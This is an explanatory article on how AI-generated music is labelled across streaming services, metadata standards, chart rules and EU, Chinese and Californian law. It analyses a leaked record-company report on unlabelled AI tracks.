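Three days after the announcement, Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) reported that no major streaming service had said it would adopt the labels. Services that have since announced labels have used their own wording. Spotify and Apple announced "AI Persona" and "Made With AI" in August, and YouTube's October label has only one category.

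DIMA (2026), a trade association whose members include Apple Music, Spotify, Tidal and YouTube, responded that it looked forward to more detailed and accurate data about AI use. Music Business Worldwide noted that DIMA didn't say whether its members would adopt the labels. The record companies want services to display labels, and the services want reliable information from the record companies. The services have a point, because the scheme relies on artists, record labels and distributors to declare AI use, and a standard icon does little good if the people uploading most of the AI music don't declare it.

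According to Hypebot, Suno supported transparency and pointed to its work on watermarks. Suno also said AI developers alone shouldn't decide how services present AI use to listeners, though the July scheme doesn't call for that.

### How an AI credit reaches a service

The record industry already has a standard format for sending this information. DDEX, a standards organisation founded in 2006, maintains the Electronic Release Notification (ERN), a message that record companies and distributors send to streaming services about their releases. The message lists titles, artists, credits and the countries where a service may offer the music. Recent versions also have fields for AI.

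The distributor LabelGrid's technical guide, *XML reference*, includes sample data for an invented single, "Midnight Run" by Luna Wave. If Sarah Chen produced the track without AI but a model generated the vocals, the record label would report this on a form with one menu for AI in the recording, another for AI in the composition and a separate setting for the cover. LabelGrid would then convert the answers into values that the streaming service's software can read.

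| Part of the message | AI value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Partly | AI generated some of the track |
| Sarah Chen, producer | None | Chen's contribution involved no generative AI |
| "GenerativeAI", vocalist | All | A model generated the vocals |
| Cover image | None | The cover involved no generative AI |
| Whole release | Partly | The highest value among the track and cover |

The service decides what to show listeners. Spotify could display an AI credit for the vocals. Under the July scheme, the song should carry the "AI-Generated" label if the AI vocals are the lead vocals, even though the recording's value is only "Partly". A service would have to check the individual credits to choose the right label, but "vocalist" alone doesn't distinguish a lead singer from a choir.

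### Where the information gets lost

DDEX acknowledges that its format conveys the amount of AI in a recording only at "a very simple level" for now. The biggest problem is that the value "Partly" covers both minor AI assistance and AI that generated "material portions", which are separate answers on LabelGrid's form. Apple requires a tag only for material use, and a service with a similar rule couldn't tell from "Partly" alone whether a recording needs one.

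Combining the recording and the composition causes a different mistake. LabelGrid gives the track the higher of the two values. If a band plays and sings a song that a model wrote, the composition is "All", so the track becomes "All". A service that translated "All" into "AI-Generated" would then put that label on the band's recording, although the July scheme doesn't cover compositions.

LabelGrid's conversion also seems to conflict with the standard. Sound Credit (2026), which sells software for recording music credits, says that a recording marked "All" should list only AI contributors. The credits would have to omit the band's members, or the message would be inconsistent.

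The value for a whole release has a similar weakness, because a generated cover is enough to make it "All" even if every song on the album is human-made. This does no harm if the service uses the values for each track, but labelling the whole album as AI-generated would be unfair to the musicians.

The generator's name can also be lost. Sound Credit's software lets musicians record which AI tool they used, but LabelGrid's message replaces the contributor's name with the fixed term "GenerativeAI". A service that receives the message can't tell whether a song was made with a licensed or an unlicensed generator.

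A service may not receive the AI fields, because the original version 4.3 of ERN doesn't include them. LabelGrid recommends the later version 4.3.2. As of May 2026, YouTube's guide to its feed for labels and distributors listed versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3. If "4.3" there means only the original version, a distributor would have to tell YouTube about AI use some other way. YouTube may have updated the feed before it launched its AI label in October.

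A service might not display the data it receives. Spotify accepts AI credits only for roles that AI fully generated, and it doesn't require suppliers to add them to older releases. A singer's performance that a model partly reworked could be marked "Partly" in the message but have no AI credit on Spotify.

All of this assumes the first person to fill in the form knows the answers. A producer may finish a song months before its release and use sounds from several collaborators. Venable (2026) describes a proposal for studio software to record which models and source materials people use while they make music. DDEX already has a standard for passing on information from studio sessions, which could carry these details. This would help honest musicians, including anyone who has to prove that a detection tool is wrong. It wouldn't help much with someone who downloads a finished song from Suno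 and never opens any studio software.

### Keeping AI songs out of the charts

On 29 July the three major record companies, Sony Music, Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, joined eight others in asking chart compilers to restrict AI music. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* lists six conditions for a recording made with generative AI:

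- Any AI service used is "properly authorised and lawful".
- The recording is "substantially human made".
- It raises no concerns about manipulation of streams or charts.
- It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
- Releasing it doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
- Streaming services tell listeners about the AI use, as laws or industry labelling standards require.

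The companies argue that many AI songs come from generators trained on artists' music without permission, and that the songs are often linked to streaming fraud. A chart position brings free publicity, so keeping fraudulent hits off the charts is reasonable. The condition about authorised AI services is harder to defend, because charts are supposed to measure what people play and buy.

It would also be hard to apply, because Warner, Universal and Sony signed the same principles but might disagree about whether a Suno song meets them. Warner settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and became its partner, while Universal and Sony are still suing.

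Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) notes that artists would have to name every AI tool they used, and chart compilers would need a list of licensed tools. The tool's name may not reach the streaming service, as LabelGrid's message shows. Complete Music Update adds that the last condition would make the voluntary labels "somewhat less voluntary" for anyone who hopes to chart.

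That may be the proposal's most useful effect, since record labels would have a reason to declare minor AI use. But it would also tempt them to call an AI-generated song "AI-Assisted", because labelling the song accurately would keep it off the chart.

#### How chart compilers replied

On 30 July, IFPI (2026) said it was introducing the principles in the charts it runs directly, such as those in Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and much of the Middle East and Southeast Asia. It was also working with its national groups on more than 20 others, including those in France, Germany and Australia. The main British and American charts weren't on either list.

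Months earlier, in January, Sweden's official chart had excluded "I Know, You're Not Mine" after it emerged that the singer, Jacub, was an AI creation. The song had topped Spotify's Swedish ranking. Milmo (2026) reported in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts* that only parts of the song were AI-made.

ARIA (2026), the trade body that compiles Australia's music charts, announced on 25 August that it would exclude "wholly AI-generated tracks" from charts dated 31 August onwards. An AI version of "Like a Prayer" had reached number two on the country's chart of Australian singles in May and was still fourth when the new rules came out, according to PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*.

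The rule is broader than "wholly" suggests, because ARIA uses the July scheme's definitions. A song is ineligible if its lead vocal or a key instrumental part is AI-generated, even if people performed everything else. Songs can still chart if they use AI backing vocals under a human lead, AI mastering or an AI drum machine, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

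ARIA has left out the condition about authorised AI services for now because licensing deals are changing quickly. That seems wise, since ARIA can enforce the other conditions without deciding which generators are legitimate.

It is less clear what ARIA will do with songs that AI wrote. PBS quotes an ARIA statement that humans must have written the song, but the July definitions don't cover composition. A band that performs an AI-written song could therefore be eligible under the definitions but not under the statement.

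ARIA can remove an ineligible song from past charts, adjust other songs' positions and take back a number-one award. Artists can submit evidence in their defence, and a dispute can go to ARIA's chart committee and then to its board. The board may not be a neutral judge of AI music, because ARIA is a record industry body.

On the day of ARIA's announcement, Billboard, which publishes the main American charts, introduced tools to label AI-generated content and enforce its existing rules, Stereogum reported. An AI-generated song, Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz", had already entered the Billboard Hot 100.

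The labels will draw on Luminate (2026), which supplies Billboard's chart data. Luminate first looks for suspicious artists and songs in its database, then checks them with audio matching. By August it had found thousands of AI-generated items but wasn't yet showing the labels to customers. It also warned that some AI music would remain untagged because it hadn't checked the whole database.

Luminate uses the words "AI Generated" only for tracks made entirely by AI. A real band with a generated lead singer could therefore be labeled "AI-Generated" under the July scheme but not in Luminate's data, which is the kind of confusion a common scheme is supposed to prevent.

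### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives one duty to companies that provide generators and another to people who use them.

The Act requires a company that provides a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as AI-generated. This duty covers synthetic audio, so Suno has to mark its songs. The mark can be inaudible, and the duty does not require a visible label on a streaming service.

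The duty to tell the public is much narrower. For audio, it covers only deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A producer who releases a song in a clone of a famous singer's voice would have to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. Velia, the invented singer from the comparison of Apple and Spotify, probably isn't a deep fake because she doesn't resemble an existing person. The duty also doesn't apply to personal, non-professional uses of AI.

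The Act relaxes the disclosure rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The producer still has to disclose the cloned voice, but in a way that doesn't spoil the song. Sound Credit, which sells credits software and so would benefit, argues that song credits are an ideal place for this. Credits may not be enough, because the Act also requires that people get the information clearly, no later than when they first encounter the content, and hardly anyone reads the credits before pressing play. A notice beside the track would be safer.

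Sound Credit also says that these obligations cover any music that people in the EU can hear, wherever its maker lives. The Act can apply to producers outside the EU, but most of them don't make deep fakes and so have nothing to disclose under this rule.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Sound Credit. The EU amended the Act that summer through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council approved on 29 June. The political agreement reached in May gave companies with generators on the market before August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

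A streaming service doesn't take on either duty just by playing a song, so the Act required neither YouTube's label nor Deezer's filter. Google must, however, mark the songs that Lyria generates. If other developers' marks survive editing and delivery, YouTube and Deezer could use them to identify songs that their detection tools miss.

### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go much further. Providers of AI generators must put a mark in the file's metadata and, for some content, including synthetic voices, add a notice that people can hear or see. Anyone who uploads AI-generated content to an online platform must declare it.

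Platforms have to check for the metadata and show a notice that matches the evidence. If the metadata contains a mark, the notice says that the content is AI-generated. If only the uploader has declared it, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, the notice must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. This is more informative than YouTube's single label, because listeners can see how sure the platform is.

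These rules would require a label like YouTube's, probably on more songs, since they have no "primarily" threshold. But they aren't why YouTube introduced its label, because China blocks YouTube.

California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the EU's rule for generators. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and explicitly covers audio. Developers must embed a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible or audible one, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must identify the company and the generator, which would supply the information missing from LabelGrid's message.

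From January 2027, amendments made in 2025 will require large online platforms to look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and to let users see what that data contains. The definition of these platforms covers social media and file-sharing platforms, so it probably includes YouTube's main site. It doesn't mention music-streaming services, so Deezer and YouTube Music may fall outside it.

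| Law | Generator's developer | Uploader | Streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must add machine-readable marks | Must disclose deep fakes made for professional purposes | No duty just for playing a song |
| China's labelling measures | Must mark metadata and sometimes add a notice | Must declare AI content | Must check and label AI content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Must embed hidden disclosures if it has over a million monthly users | No general duty to declare | Large platforms must show provenance data from 2027, but music services may not count |

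None of these laws requires a filter like Deezer's.

Under a new Australian code described in ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026), commercial radio stations must tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast. This rule wouldn't require them to disclose that a song they play has an AI singer.

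## A record company's report on missing labels

On 7 December 2026 the British newspaper the Guardian published findings from a leaked report by one of the three major record companies and from its own checks. It didn't say whether the report came from Universal, Sony or Warner. According to Houghton, Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal all carried AI-generated tracks that had millions of plays and no AI label. The same fully AI-generated release could have a label on one service and none on another.

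### How the company and the newspaper checked

Few details of the company's method are public. Neither Houghton nor the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in its summary of *The Guardian*'s report, says how many tracks the company checked, how it chose them or when it checked them.

The Guardian found that users of all five services could easily reach AI-made music with nothing identifying it as AI, according to Zazoom's *Le principali piattaforme di streaming continuano a riprodurre musica generata dall’intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The Guardian then sent specific tracks and artist pages to the companies. Anyone with the apps can confirm that a label is missing, but establishing that a track should have one is much harder, and neither Houghton nor Anadolu explains how the record company did this.

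Deezer's rating as the most consistent labeller is worth less if the record company started from songs that Deezer had tagged and then looked them up elsewhere, because Deezer was then bound to do well. This method is easy to use. Music Business Worldwide's *Label the slop* describes hearing a song by an act called Sunlashed in a clothes shop, finding the act tagged as AI on Deezer, and then finding no label on Spotify, Apple Music or Amazon Music. Such a check can find missing labels on the other services but never on Deezer. The record company must have used some other evidence as well, because it found unlabelled tracks on Deezer too. But if it relied partly on Deezer's tags or licensed Deezer's tool, the rating is still too generous.

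The dates matter as well, because some of the labels were very new.

| Service | Labels shown to listeners since | Age on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | June 2025 | About 18 months |
| Tidal | July 2026 | Under five months |
| Spotify (artist profiles) | Mid-September 2026, as planned | Under three months |
| YouTube Music | 14 October 2026 | Under eight weeks |
| Apple Music | No launch reported | – |

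If the company did its checks in September, it would have found no labels on YouTube Music because YouTube hadn't introduced them yet. These accounts also don't make clear whether "YouTube" means YouTube Music or the main app, and in October YouTube had given no launch date for labels in the main app. Deezer started more than a year before every other service, which probably explains part of its lead.

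### Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue

The best-known acts in the report are Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. Sienna Rose, who appears on Spotify as a neo-soul singer, had over 3.2 million monthly listeners there in January 2026 and three songs in its Viral Top 50, according to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026). RouteNote found that her monthly listeners had fallen to about 438,000 by September. Spotify's labels for artist profiles can't explain much of that fall, since they weren't due until mid-September.

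The evidence that Rose is an AI creation is strong but circumstantial. At least 45 tracks came out under her name between 28 September and 5 December 2025, about one every day and a half. Journalists found no live performances, and no singer has publicly claimed to be the voice on the recordings. RouteNote points out that somebody must run the project, and that none of this proves AI made every part of every song.

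The most direct evidence came from Deezer's tool. TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* reported that Deezer had flagged all of Rose's music, but the Deezer statement it quotes covers only "the majority" of her albums. Some of her albums therefore had no tag in early 2026, perhaps because the tool missed them or because they contain enough human performance to fall outside Deezer's policy.

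Enlly Blue is a harder case because the project both admits to using AI and credits people. Its Spotify biography mentions "touches of creative AI", and RouteNote credits human arrangers, a composer and lyricists on the album *Shadows & Soul*. Fast Company Middle East's *This AI-generated song got a very human makeover* calls the project's best-known song, "Through My Soul", one of the first AI-generated hits. The composer Adrian Younge later arranged a version for human musicians.

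Nobody outside the project knows which parts of the original recordings the credited people made. The recordings are fully AI-generated if those people wrote the songs and a model produced all the sound, but only partly AI-generated if one of them played guitar over a generated voice.

In the second case, the same song could get different labels without any service making a mistake. Apple would almost certainly require a tag, while Deezer and Tidal wouldn't need to label it. YouTube might or might not label it, depending on how it interprets "primarily", and Spotify's decision would depend on the singer's picture. So some of the inconsistency in the leaked report may come from the services' different rules.

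Neither Houghton nor Anadolu compares how each service labels the same release by either act. The clearest public example is still from Deezer's forum in November 2025, where *Softly Floating* had a tag and "Through My Soul" didn't. Different production methods could explain this, but different rules between services can't, since both were on Deezer.

Some of these listeners would learn from a label that a song was made with AI. GOOD's *If a song moves you, does it matter who made it?* reports that Enlly Blue's video on YouTube passed 10 million views in six months. Some of the comments the article quotes praise the song as the work of AI, while another says "she got a good voice".

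### How the companies responded

YouTube responded by updating the tracks the Guardian had flagged, and Anadolu reports that it added the missing labels. YouTube also said that all uploads must follow its community guidelines, however they are made, but this doesn't explain why the labels were missing. Its tools may have failed to recognise the songs, or may not have reached that part of the catalogue in the label's first weeks. Either way, YouTube should label AI songs with millions of plays before a newspaper flags them. It could have staff check the most popular suspected AI acts by hand.

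Apple said it was asking the record labels and distributors behind the flagged tracks to review them and confirm any AI use by adding tags. But Anadolu reports that Apple did not say whether it would label AI content. The two accounts could both be right, because Apple's answer concerns tags that suppliers attach and listeners don't see. Apple has promised labels for listeners but hasn't launched them yet, so even correctly tagged songs appear unlabelled on Apple Music.

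Asking the supplier first protects wrongly accused musicians, but the supplier is the company that left out the tag. Belfiore reported that Apple has its own tool for checking tags, but Houghton doesn't say what results it gave for these songs.

Spotify said that it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans, which matches its published rule. However, the Guardian had also flagged AI acts presenting themselves as human musicians, and these still had no label when it published its article. Houghton doesn't name them, but Rose would fit the description. TechRadar found TikTok and Instagram accounts in her name with videos of a realistic-looking woman, including one that shows her on a podcast with no name.

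Spotify is starting its reviews with larger profiles, and an act with hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners should count as one. Spotify may not have finished reviewing these acts in the label's first three months. Enlly Blue's mention of "touches of creative AI" doesn't replace a label, because it sounds as if a human singer used some software.

Spotify also told the Guardian that its algorithms and playlists don't promote AI-generated music. That claim is broader than its August policy, which holds back only AI personas. Around the time of Rose's peak, Spotify had said it "does not promote or penalise tracks created using AI tools", according to The Post Millennial's *Fake AI singer on Spotify has nearly 3 MILLION listeners*. The August policy also applies only to acts that Spotify has identified, so songs by an invented singer it hasn't recognised can still turn up in people's mixes.

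Spotify's other evidence was its removal of 75 million "spammy tracks", which Houghton dates to October. But Spotify announced that figure in September 2025. In October 2026 it said it had taken 50 million tracks out of recommendations, without necessarily deleting them, according to Holt (2026) in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*. Houghton may have combined the two announcements. Neither number measures how many AI-generated tracks have labels.

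Deezer blamed the missing labels on tools that strip the traces of AI from a recording, and expected a future update to catch the flagged songs. This is plausible, but Deezer's researchers had acknowledged that their tool could detect only songs from certain generators, according to Michigan Public (2025). And if "Through My Soul" was among the flagged songs, a complaint about the song's missing tag had been on Deezer's forum for 13 months. Deezer could follow YouTube and fix famous cases by hand while it works on the update.

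Tidal didn't respond to the newspaper. Its ban on fully AI-generated music was due to start two days later, which would make the missing labels matter more. The ban relies on the same kinds of evidence as the label, so a track will probably stay on Tidal if the distributor hasn't declared it as AI-generated and Tidal's tool hasn't recognised it.

### The case against voluntary disclosure

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that the services were taking a "very permissive" approach. He said they still rely too much on uploaders to disclose AI use voluntarily. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* had made the same criticism of Apple's tags.

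This is a good objection to Apple's system and to Spotify's AI credits. It applies less well to Deezer, which uses detection to tag songs, and only partly to YouTube, which combines detection with information from its suppliers. Deezer and YouTube still have unlabelled tracks, so dropping voluntary disclosure wouldn't solve the whole problem.

Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the former chief executive of the trade body UK Music, rejected the claim that AI music is too hard to police. He pointed to Deezer's removal of royalties, Tidal's ban and YouTube's tools against fakes. These examples show that a service can act on an AI song once the song has been identified. The leaked report, however, is about songs the services hadn't identified or hadn't labelled, and withholding royalties doesn't help find those.

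Tom Morrison, a British Liberal Democrat MP, called for a national investigation and faster copyright reform, aimed at generators such as Suno. Copyright reform could change which songs a company may use to train a model, but it wouldn't lead to a label on Sienna Rose unless it also required generators to mark their output or services to look for the marks. An investigation could be more useful, particularly if it made the services reveal how many AI tracks they have found and left unlabelled.

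### How common missing labels are

The leaked report is good evidence that popular AI songs lacked labels. It can't show how often this happens unless the record company checked a representative sample, and neither Houghton's account nor Anadolu's suggests that it did.

A list of missing labels doesn't show how much of its AI-generated music a service labels. If a service labels 9,000 of its 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks, somebody looking for failures can still choose 50 from the 1,000 it missed. They could make an equally long list if the service had labelled only 1,000.

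Even a correct percentage of tracks labelled could mislead, because a few songs get most of the plays. Suppose a service labels 9,900 of its 10,000 AI tracks, and each of these has 1,000 plays, while the 100 it misses have a million plays each. The service could truthfully report that it labels 99% of AI tracks, although about 91% of plays of AI music would have no label. This is the best defence of a report that concentrates on famous acts, since missing labels on their songs affect the most listeners.

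The record company also has an interest in the result. The three major record companies compete with AI music for listeners and royalties, and all three sued Suno and Udio in 2024. Warner has since settled with both and Universal with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Music Business Worldwide reported that Dennis Kooker, a senior Sony Music executive, made widespread labelling by the streaming services his central demand at an industry event in March.

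The individual findings could still be right. The Guardian found unlabelled music itself, and YouTube added labels to the tracks the newspaper flagged. But a company that wants more labelling has much more reason to look for missing labels than for wrong ones. None of the findings that Houghton and Anadolu describe concerns a human musician whose songs carry an AI label by mistake. A service that labelled songs on weaker evidence would have had fewer missing labels and looked better in this report, but it would also have harmed more musicians like Zao.

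A major record company can check for that harm better than most, because it owns a huge catalogue of human recordings. Many were made before music generators existed, and the company often has the session files for newer ones. It could take a random sample of a few thousand recordings and count how many carry an AI label on each service.
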